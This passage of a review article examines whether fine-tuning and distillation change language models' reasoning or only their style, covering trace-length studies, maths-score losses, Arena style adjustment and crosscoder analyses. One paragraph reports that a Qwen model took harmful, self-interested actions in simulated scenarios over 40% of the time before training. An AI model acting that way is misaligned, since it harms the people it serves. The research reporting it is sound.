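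In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on the test problems and compared them with models trained on separate problems. With reinforcement learning this made no difference, and the larger model scored 74.0% on the maths test either way. With supervised learning on bare answers, training on the test problems gave 79.0% on the school maths set, against 19.7% for training on separate problems, as one would expect from memorisation. Chen and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning result to the tests, whose problems may be too similar to the training problems to reveal anything. That may be right, but the result also suggests that the models memorised few answers during reinforcement learning, even when trained on the test problems.

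### Whether effort follows difficulty

People usually take longer to solve harder problems. If a model's trace helps it reach the answer, the trace should generally be longer for harder problems too, whereas a model that has copied only the look of long traces might write long ones for every problem. In a January 2026 study, Hu and colleagues compared the trace lengths of 14 models with people's reaction times on the same problems, taken from an earlier study by de Varda and colleagues. The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes.

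For each model, the team correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human reaction time. A correlation of 1 would mean the two logarithms rose together in a perfectly straight line.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.640 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.558 | 95.9 |
| Six students distilled from R1 | 0.341 | 90.0 |
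| Six chat models from the students' families | 0.534 | 85.7 |

The students followed human difficulty much less closely than their teacher did, and less closely than ordinary chat models of the same sizes. Hu and colleagues call this mimicry and conclude that distillation passes on the length of reasoning without its function.

That is hard to accept in full, because the students answered more problems correctly than the chat models, averaging 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms. They had learned something useful, even if their use of tokens was less human-like.

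The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper treats the chat models as the students before distillation, but at least some of the students started from versions without chat training, so they share a starting point with the chat models and were not built from them. The paper also counted only the marked reasoning section for the students but the whole response for the chat models.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to students inflating their former output by a constant factor of about 2.44. That can't be the cause, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor comes from comparing average tokens per correct answer, so it may describe the students' overall wordiness, but their output on individual problems must have changed in some less regular way.

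A more basic objection is that resembling human effort is not the same as reasoning validly. Longer questions take people longer to read and may lead models to write more, so a program that only counted the words in each question might correlate with human times too. In *PNAS*, Vankov and colleagues replied to the original study that correlation alone doesn't show that models and people reason alike, and de Varda and colleagues answered that trace length is linked to accuracy and to several known sources of difficulty.

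A valid method of reasoning can take more effort on problems that people find easier. A model might solve in one line a syllogism that puzzles most people, and need a page for a judgement they make at a glance. To find out what training changed, it would be better to measure each problem's difficulty by how often the base model fails it than by how hard people find it.

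## Models that lose maths scores after copying another model's voice

A fall in scores can be as misleading as a rise about whether training changed a model's reasoning. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. Some of the fine-tuned models then did much worse at mathematics. A little further training on their own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the loss, even though those answers had nothing to do with the maths tests.

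The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In most runs the team trained only a small adapter. Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores mostly held up on instruction-following (IFEval) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU) but fell on MATH500 and olympiad problems, by amounts that varied a lot between student-teacher pairings. An MMLU answer takes a single token, whereas the maths problems usually need long working. Within MATH500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few maths problems from the chat data made no difference, so the students can't have picked up bad mathematics from them.

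### Weak teachers, surprising text and noise

Answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the Qwen models' maths scores, so imitating a less capable teacher probably doesn't explain all of the loss. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger losses, but the line the team fitted to all the teacher-student pairs still predicts a substantial loss when teacher and student are equally good. That line is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the Llama models, which are poor at maths and whose answers tend to lower students' scores the most.

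The unpredictability of the teacher's text does not seem to explain the losses well, though learning such text could change the student's weights erratically. Unpredictability is usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing from at each step, and perplexity correlated only weakly with the losses. The team also trained students on Llama-8B's lists of three-digit numbers, which had even higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

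A list of numbers contains no prose to imitate, though, so surprising prose might still be harmful. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy had several models rewrite the same set of answers and trained a small Qwen model on each version. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was 73–74% before training. It fell to 67–69% after training on rewrites by the small model itself or a larger Qwen model, and to 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. The score fell further when the text was more surprising to the small model, but surprise varied with the identity of the writer, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The pattern also didn't hold on 400 maths problems, where scores fell by similar amounts whichever model had written the text.

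The May team tested a third possibility, that fine-tuning had simply added noise to the weights. It trained students on an equal mix of their own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. On maths problems, the student did as well as before training when the prompt named mode A, but badly when it named mode B. The same weights produced both results, so the ability was still there. Two Qwen models showed this separation even when the team trained all their weights instead of an adapter, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes after full training. The team guesses that Llama-70B had trouble telling its own answers from those of its teacher, a smaller related model, but that doesn't explain why it had kept the modes apart when the team trained only an adapter.

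### An unfamiliar way of working

The team's preferred explanation is that the students had to reason in a style they had never practised, because earlier training had taught them to solve problems in their own style. Qwen models, for instance, set out mathematics with typeset equations and structured formatting, often even in chat, but stopped doing so after learning from Llama-8B's chat answers.

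Some Qwen3 models can answer either directly or after a separate stretch of reasoning. The team trained two of them on the teacher's direct answers, then switched the reasoning on for the tests. Their maths scores fell less, presumably because the training hadn't changed how they write when they reason. In another experiment, the team put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the tests. Because the prompt already supplies the teacher's voice, the student should absorb less of it. This protected Qwen-235B and DeepSeek fairly well, but Llama-70B and Qwen-4B less. As a control, the team used ten answers by a Qwen model instead, and these never helped.

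"Voice" is a slightly misleading word for what went wrong, because a drastic change of tone did little harm as long as the student had written the text itself. The team also asked models to answer chat requests like pirates, then trained each model on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. Maths scores barely moved. IFEval scores did fall, because the test penalises some features of pirate talk.

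This matters because the team defines reasoning style broadly, to include phrases, formatting, how a model breaks up a problem and what it checks. If a student model stops substituting its solutions back into the equation because its teacher never does so in chat, it has stopped using a method as well as changed its style, even if it could still use that method.

### Getting the scores back

To test whether the maths ability had survived, the team took student models that had learned from Llama-8B and briefly trained them on chat answers they had written before learning from it. Most quickly returned to their original maths scores. A small number of chat answers can't teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the students must have kept the ability. After full training, the Qwen models also recovered completely, while Llama-70B recovered only in part.

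The team also started the student's reply with the opening of a solution it had written before the training. An opening reveals some of the working and could help any model, so the team gave the same Qwen openings to Llama models for comparison. The altered Qwen model improved much faster. This is decent evidence that a push towards its old style was enough to raise its scores, though a model that is weaker at maths may also benefit less from a good opening.

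Other methods recovered the lost scores less completely. When Qwen-30B could make up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between the altered and original versions narrowed but did not close. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems worked for only some of the student models.

In a larger experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy studied Qwen3-32B after it had been trained on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence to all sorts of requests. The model's GPQA score had dropped from 70% to between 46% and 51%, depending on the version. Further training on Qwen's own answers to generic requests raised it to 71.2%. Extra chat training was not enough by itself to restore the score. In a separate comparison, which they ran once, the model scored 71.7% when the added answers were Qwen's own and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet had answered the same 2,956 requests.

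Failure to answer explains part of the original drop, but not all of it. One version gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training, and a longer response limit didn't help. It scored 50.5% overall, so it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, the same rate as the original model. But the questions it left unanswered were mostly the harder ones, and the original model was right more often on the questions this version did answer.

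Large, reversible losses also occur with simple facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to close to 100% when they did this early in the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

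*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network can lose nearly all access to facts it still holds. The researchers taught a network invented biographies and then trained it only on new ones. Under some conditions, its recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on them, and later declined slowly. The new training had at first moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This disrupted recall but left their positions relative to one another almost unchanged, and subtracting the shared shift prevented the collapse. The slow decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which accumulate and are not reversed. The same mechanism may not apply to the maths losses, because a method for solving equations is not a stored fact.

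Training settings also affect these losses. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller adjustments to the weights substantially reduce them, and Ren and colleagues saw some of them disappear with longer training on the same maths traces. A single low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

### The same problems in a familiar style

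If an unfamiliar style can hide an ability, it might also make a new one harder to learn. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and about 34,000 problems that the model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. They trained it on different sets of solutions to these problems: its own, GPT-5.2's corrections of them, solutions from an existing dataset, and solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. For two further sets, GPT-5.2 or a large Qwen model corrected the small model's solutions with instructions to keep its style. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths tests. The weighted training reduces the influence of tokens that the small model gives a low probability.

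| Solutions | Perplexity for the student | Ordinary SFT | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Existing dataset | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | – | 38.2 |
| Corrected by a large Qwen model in the student's style | 1.46 | – | 39.1 |

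A grading model rated GPT-5.2's own solutions highest and the student's lowest among the first four sets, but with weighted training the student learned most from its own solutions. The student also scored about four points higher after training on GPT-5.2's solutions when GPT-5.2 wrote them in the student's style.

The ranking is uncertain, partly because weighted training favours familiar text by design. With ordinary SFT, training on solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch gave slightly better results than training on the student's own. The student had also already solved every problem, so a stronger teacher had little to add.

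The corrections also changed more than style. In one puzzle about two people's ages, the student derived a wrong equation, 5a = 8k − 3, then tried k = 13, 14, 15 and 16 and happened to reach the right answer, 25. GPT-5.2 corrected the equation to 5a = 8k + 5, but it also replaced the trials with the observation that k must be a multiple of 5, a different method that may be harder for a small model to learn. Even when GPT-5.2 was told to keep the student's style, a judge found that its solutions preserved slightly less of the original content than its ordinary corrections did. So we can't attribute all four points to style.

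In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen students on the same 5,000 coding tasks and the same answers from Claude Fable 5, changing only the reasoning. One student learned from Claude's reasoning, and the other from new reasoning that a Qwen model had written to fit Claude's answers. The student with Qwen's reasoning scored 68.3% on one programming test, compared with 64.6% for the other student, and 59.5% compared with 52.4% on a second test. Wang ran each version once, and the paper promotes a service that supplies such traces. The final gap on the first test means little, because the student with Claude's reasoning was ten points ahead at one stage of training and 34 behind at another. The lead on the second test was steadier. Familiar reasoning was not enough, however, because a student that learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model from its own family,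 scored only 47.0% and 24.6%.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, instead made a teacher's style harder to learn from. They altered the activations of the teacher, a Gemma model, so that it wrote in one of four styles: informal notes, dense jargon, a digression before the solution, or a wrong attempt before the right one. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed, but students trained on a mixture of the four were roughly 6–12% less accurate on school and competition maths. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy on school maths by up to 32%, even though the teacher was most accurate when it digressed.

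Digressions and wrong attempts are content as well as style, and the informal notes often left out detail. Consistent with this, a program that reworded and reordered sentences in the traces did not help the students, but most of the harm went away when a language model rewrote the traces. Its instructions were to keep every relevant fact and calculation, cut anything irrelevant and write plainly. The original traces had contained the correct mathematics, but the students learned less of it from the cluttered versions.

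### Trying the same test on a gain

Researchers can also test whether a gain lasts by training the model further on its own earlier answers. De la Fuente and Conmy did this for a change in behaviour. Training on answers from Claude Opus had cut the rate at which Qwen took harmful, self-interested actions in simulated scenarios from over 40% to about 10%. Further training on Qwen's own generic answers undid up to 88% of that change, but at most 39% in a version first trained on documents about the same principles. The researchers ran each version once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

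If unrelated chat answers restore a lost maths score, the ability must have survived, because those answers can't have taught the mathematics. The result is harder to interpret if they remove a gain, since the new ability may be gone or may only be hidden, as the old one was in the May experiments. A gain that disappears this way was easy to displace, but it wasn't necessarily a gain in style.

After the gain has disappeared, researchers could show the trained model a few unrelated answers in the style it had learned, and show the base model the same answers. If only the trained model's maths scores rose, the training must have left something in its weights that the base model lacked. If both models' scores rose equally, the answers would be eliciting an ability the model had before training.

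## A preference-tuned Gemma model and its leaderboard rise

As with the ChatGPT imitators, training can raise people's opinion of a model while its graded scores stay almost the same. In September 2024, a modified version of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open chat model from Google with nine billion weights, ranked 25th on a leaderboard based on human votes, while the original ranked 36th.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made the new version by preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Gemma itself wrote up to five answers to each prompt. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, then scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. SimPO gives an answer y to a prompt x the value

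r(y) = (β / |y|) · log p(y | x),

where p is the probability the model gives the answer, |y| is its number of tokens and β sets the scale. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from getting low values just because they have more tokens. Training then reduces

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − γ ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, ideally by at least the margin γ.

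Gemma wrote both answers in every pair, so it had no solutions from a stronger model to copy. The reward model's choices could still have taught it something, including which answers were correct. Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* reports about 100 minutes of training on eight processors and lists these results. In the first two tests, GPT-4 Turbo judges Gemma's answers against another model's.

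| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 51.1 | 72.4 | +17% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 40.8 | 59.1 | +27% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.4 | 88.0 | −14% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.7 | 72.2 | −14% |

The chat scores rose by about 20 points, while the maths and exam scores barely moved. SimPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chat score on AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 53.7% but cut its maths score on GSM8K from 78.5% to 57.4%. Smaller adjustments to the weights avoided nearly all of the maths loss but gave a smaller chat gain.

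### From votes to ratings

The leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, shows a visitor two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and the visitor picks the better one. To turn these votes into ratings, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength, s. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

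A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In September 2025, the SimPO version led the original by 20 points overall. At that lead, it would win about 53% of direct contests between them.

A lead that small can still move a model up many places if other models have similar ratings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes could reorder the top models. The difference in ratings is therefore more informative than the rise of 11 places.

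### Adjusting for length and layout

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the leaderboard added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄).

The four z variables compare the answers' lengths and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. The program estimates the weights w and the models' strengths together from the votes. The adjusted strengths are meant to show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout.

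Suppose a model wins 53% of its contests against the predecessor of an equally popular rival, and its longer answers add 0.2 to the sum inside σ. A 53% win rate corresponds to a sum of 0.12, so the difference in strength must be 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08. If the styles were equal, the model would win 48% of the time.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit in the length variable raises a 50% win rate to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

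For *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues looked up the two Gemma models' ratings with and without this adjustment. The table shows the SimPO version's lead over the original in rating points.

| Type of prompt | Lead before adjustment | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10 | −12 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Hard prompts | 25 | 17 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
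| Chinese | 40 | 27 |
| English | 23 | 20 |
| Overall | 20 | 15 |

They suggest that stylistic polish and formatting, rather than better reasoning or factual accuracy, may explain much of the improvement. The maths results fit this well, since voters preferred the new version's maths answers although its GSM8K score had hardly changed. Adjusting for length and layout removed about two thirds of the lead in coding but only a quarter of the overall lead, so these features, as measured here, explain only a minority of the rise.

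The maths deficit is uncertain. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of contests and a 12-point deficit means winning about 48%, and the paper gives no margins of error. Distinguishing the 10-point lead from an even split would take more than 4,000 votes in direct contests. The 22-point drop is probably more reliable than either rating difference, because both differences come from the same votes.

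Some of the remaining lead could also come from aspects of style that the four variables don't measure. Arena later added variables for the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a Gemini model classified. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models with an expressive style, such as Grok-3, fell in the adjusted ranking. Neither set of variables includes how confident an answer sounds, which had made crowdworkers overlook errors in earlier experiments.

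The adjustment can also remove credit for real improvements. A solution to the quartic equation that shows the substitution is longer than a list of four roots, and more useful to someone who wants to check the answer. LMSYS similarly notes that a written chain of thought can make an answer both longer and better. The regression attributes part of the resulting votes to length, so it may lower the rating of a model that explains its work well. It also assumes that a given difference in style has the same effect for every model.

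These effects also vary between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site returned to unadjusted ratings for web-search answers in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. Researchers could measure the effect of presentation directly by rewriting the same answers in different layouts and randomly assigning the versions to voters. LMSYS proposed randomised trials in 2024 because its regression can only find correlations.

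### How a crosscoder compares two models

Another way to find out what SimPO changed is to compare the models themselves. One simple method is to find the tokens on which two models disagree most. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), this method mostly found formatting details, such as whether a model wrote headings or bold text.

Boughorbel and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which compares the two models' activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It works as follows:

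1. Both models process the same text, and the researchers record the activations from the same layer of each.
2. An encoder turns each pair of recordings into one list of feature strengths. A feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to a concept, such as a request for a summary. The list covers many thousands of features, but nearly all have a strength of zero at any given token.
3. Two decoders use this list to reconstruct the activations, one for each model. Every feature therefore has two directions, which show how it appears in each model's activations.
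4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders until the reconstructions are as accurate as possible with only a few active features.

If f_j is the strength of feature j, the reconstruction for the base model is

h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base + b_base,

and the one for the tuned model has the same form with its own directions and constant. The length of a direction, written ‖d‖, shows how much the feature contributes to that model. Researchers compare the two lengths with

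Δ_j = ½ · [ 1 + (‖d_j,tuned‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,tuned‖, ‖d_j,base‖) ].

A feature with equal lengths in both models scores 0.5. One with length 2 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model scores 0.75, and one with length 0 in the base model scores 1. A score near 1 suggests that the feature belongs only to the tuned model, and a score near 0 suggests that it belongs only to the base model.

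Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features. Between four and five thousand features were unique to each model, and the team could not readily interpret most of them. A few thousand shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models. The team suspected that the tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, which counting unique features would not reveal.

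### Shared features that look unique

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the researchers found that many supposedly unique features exist in both models. The fault comes from the original way of limiting the number of active features, which adds a penalty of

f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

for each one. Suppose both models represent false statements, but the base model does so weakly. Including the feature in the base model's reconstruction may improve accuracy by less than the penalty costs, so training shrinks its direction to zero. The feature then looks as if fine-tuning created it. The crosscoder can also reconstruct the same concept with one feature in the tuned model and a combination of others in the base model, which again makes a shared concept look unique.

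To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction in the tuned model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the best multiple for the tuned model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. In a comparison of a small Gemma model with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that the original method had classed as unique to the chat model failed this kind of check.

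A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely avoids the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and drops the penalty on the length of their directions. To test whether these features affected behaviour, the team added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. At the start of a response, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ scores closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

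The crosscoder still missed a lot, since the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than all its features together. Minder and colleagues also warn that it can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now becomes active in different situations. That is close to the distinction between new inference and elicitation, so even a correctly identified feature would not show which had occurred.

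### What changed inside Gemma

Boughorbel and colleagues used BatchTopK and Minder's checks on layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma models, with 114,688 features. They compared the original chat model and the SimPO version separately with their shared pretrained model. The original chat model had 113 features that the pretrained model lacked, and the SimPO version had 92. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes.

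The paper reports how each class's share of the features changed. The approximate counts in the table are based on totals of 112 and 89 features, which fit the reported percentages.

| Class | Original chat model | SimPO version | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
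| Interaction with the user | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised abilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The paper's most striking percentages come from even smaller counts. Features for following instructions rose by 151.7%, from two to four, and features for detecting hallucinations (invented facts) fell by 68.5%, from four to one. The two sets also come from separately trained crosscoders, so differences of two or three features could easily be due to chance. These counts are too small to support the paper's suggestion that SimPO replaced some self-checking with more confident answers.

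The labels are uncertain as well. A feature that becomes active on text with invented facts might help the model detect them, or might just respond to the subject of the text. To find out, the researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the model's answers changed, as Minder and colleagues did with whole sets of features. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance. None of the 30 categories covers mathematics, so the counts can't explain the fall in the maths rating.

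A comparison with DPO, an older preference-tuning method, further weakens the explanation. Starting from the same Gemma model, DPO produced almost the same Arena-Hard score as SimPO, 58.9% against 59.1%. Yet in five of the seven classes, the share of features moved in the opposite direction from SimPO's. Under DPO, the share for safety fell and the share for error handling rose, so SimPO's shifts in those two classes don't seem necessary for a large gain in chat scores.

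Comparing the original chat model directly with the SimPO version is more informative. Boughorbel and colleagues tried this first and found no features unique to either model, so they turned to the pretrained model. They suggest that SimPO mainly adjusted surface preferences without creating new internal representations. The result is consistent with that, but also with the model having learned to use existing features more effectively, for example to follow instructions more reliably. The comparison also covers only one layer, and a crosscoder can miss changes that affect behaviour. The case that training changed style rather than reasoning therefore rests mainly on the votes and the unchanged test scores, and it is much stronger for maths than for the rise as a whole.

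## Reasoning models and their base models compared internally

Researchers who compared the two Gemma chat models directly with a crosscoder found no features unique to either. Training for long reasoning changes a model's answers far more than preference tuning does, so it might produce clearer differences inside the network. Several groups have looked for such differences to find out whether the training creates new internal mechanisms or teaches the network to use those it already had.

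A difference in activations is the weakest kind of internal evidence, because any fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations in each layer of base models and their fine-tuned versions on the same test questions. In OLMo2-32B, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. A change in wording would probably appear near the output like this, but a change in the last steps of a calculation could too.

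Reading out a feature is more informative, but a feature that becomes active whenever a model is about to check its work may accompany the checking without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers have to change the feature, or transplant it into the base model, and observe the effect. Only this kind of experiment bears directly on how a model reaches its answers, and only if researchers measure the answers as well as how often the model writes "wait".

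### The same text for both models

Suppose a base model solves the quartic equation from the first section and stops after listing the four roots. The reasoning model lists the same roots, writes "Wait, let me check" and substitutes them back into the equation. A model's activations depend on all the text it has processed so far, so the activations recorded from the two models would differ even if their weights were identical. Any comparison of models' activations on their own answers therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the text.

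To separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the words, researchers can run both models on the same text and compare their activations at each token. Any difference must then come from the weights. Ideally, they would run each model on both models' answers, so that they could also measure the effect of the words by comparing one model's activations on the two texts.

When both models read the same trace from the reasoning model, some of the internal difference between them may only reflect that the trace is less predictable to the base model. The base model may also recognise a check when it reads one, although it would never start one itself. The method can therefore show what a base model is able to represent, but not what it does when it writes its own answers.

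### A signal that comes before backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used identical text to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The distilled model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked, meaning that it left one line of thought and tried another. Both models then processed these traces. For each model, the researchers calculated a direction,

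v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall).

The two models' directions came from layer 10, in a window about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which usually covers the start of the previous sentence. The directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

Next, they added each direction to a model's activations as it wrote, a method called steering. Both directions made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, with the one from the base model working about as well, but neither made the base model backtrack.

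So the base model already had the signal, but it led to backtracking only in the distilled model. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing, but something in the later layers must also have changed, since the base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait".

The signal is also active throughout the traces and doesn't closely follow the backtracking, so it is probably one of several causes. Adding random noise to the activations also affected the word count, though less. More importantly, the researchers counted words and did not measure accuracy. Models often write "wait" without changing their solution, so the experiment doesn't show that the repurposed signal helps the distilled model find answers.

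### Base models steered by reasoning models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did measure accuracy. They studied nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning alone (the ORZ family), four were students of R1, and one, QwQ-32B, had gone through both kinds of training. The method has three stages:

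1. The reasoning model writes solutions. A sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for a single model, sorts their sentences into between 5 and 15 categories according to their activations. A language model then names the categories, for example "Applying Known Formulas".
2. The base model processes the same solutions. Wherever the two models would pick different next tokens, the researchers train a direction for the current category that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice.
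3. The base model writes its own solution to a new problem while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and a program adds that category's direction to the base model's activations.

The researchers then calculated what share of the gap between the two models' scores the steering closed.

The table shows the accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, for the three reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5-32B.

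| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three maths tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but the average calculated from its published scores is about 8% for the four distilled pairs. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ.

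The paper's title is now broader than its conclusion. In their 2026 revision, Venhoff and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the reasoning steps it already has. They think distillation adds new steps or substantially changes old ones.

In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model answered incorrectly. With steering, it made an estimate, checked it, rejected it as too low, and tried particular values until it found the right answer, 17.

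The controls are good, and they show that it matters which directions the researchers add and, at least for the smaller model, where they add them. For two of the ORZ pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and school maths. With random directions of the same length, the steered model did worse than the base model. Using the trained directions but choosing the category at random closed only 20–28% of the gap. Steering at random positions closed 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

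The starting scores are less convincing. Hu, Lu and colleagues measured 75.2% on MATH500 for the same 32-billion-parameter base model, compared with 61% here. They sampled and marked answers differently, but a better prompt might have produced much of the 21-point gain without any steering. The random-direction control doesn't rule this out, because a trained direction could help the model lay out and finish its answers.

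The reasoning model also keeps supplying information while the base model writes. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the program steers 12% of them, choosing among 15 categories each time. Each choice can carry up to 3.9 bits, so the 60 choices can carry up to about 234 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires. The categories probably don't encode answers, because nothing in the method trains them to. The small number of directions doesn't rule out that they do, though Venhoff and colleagues suggest it does.

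Even a perfect result would leave part of the question open, because "learning when" can mean using a familiar method more often or combining familiar steps in an order the base model never used, which would be new inference.

The low figures for distilled models are even harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figures could reflect a weakness in how the directions were found. The second stage of training targets the reasoning model's exact next token, and models distilled from R1 write in a way that is unusual for their base models. A few directions may not be enough to reproduce all that wording. The low figures do agree with the earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering the base model never produced backtracking. For the same pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues' steering raised accuracy by less than a point on one test and lowered it on the other two.

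By contrast, Muhamed, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* and found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces repurposed features that the base model already had. Steering a base model with features important for reasoning improved its performance by 3.46%. A gain that small could come from a few more readable answers, so it is weak evidence that the base model could already reason.

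In a more informative experiment, they also stopped fine-tuning from changing certain features. The fine-tuned model did not learn to reason at all when they protected the features that both models shared, but it still did when they protected the features found only in the base model. This suggests that a model can learn to reason without the damage to its other abilities. The experiment is less decisive about reuse, because crosscoders usually class most features as shared, and protecting most of a network's features leaves little for training to change.

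### Features that only distilled models seem to have

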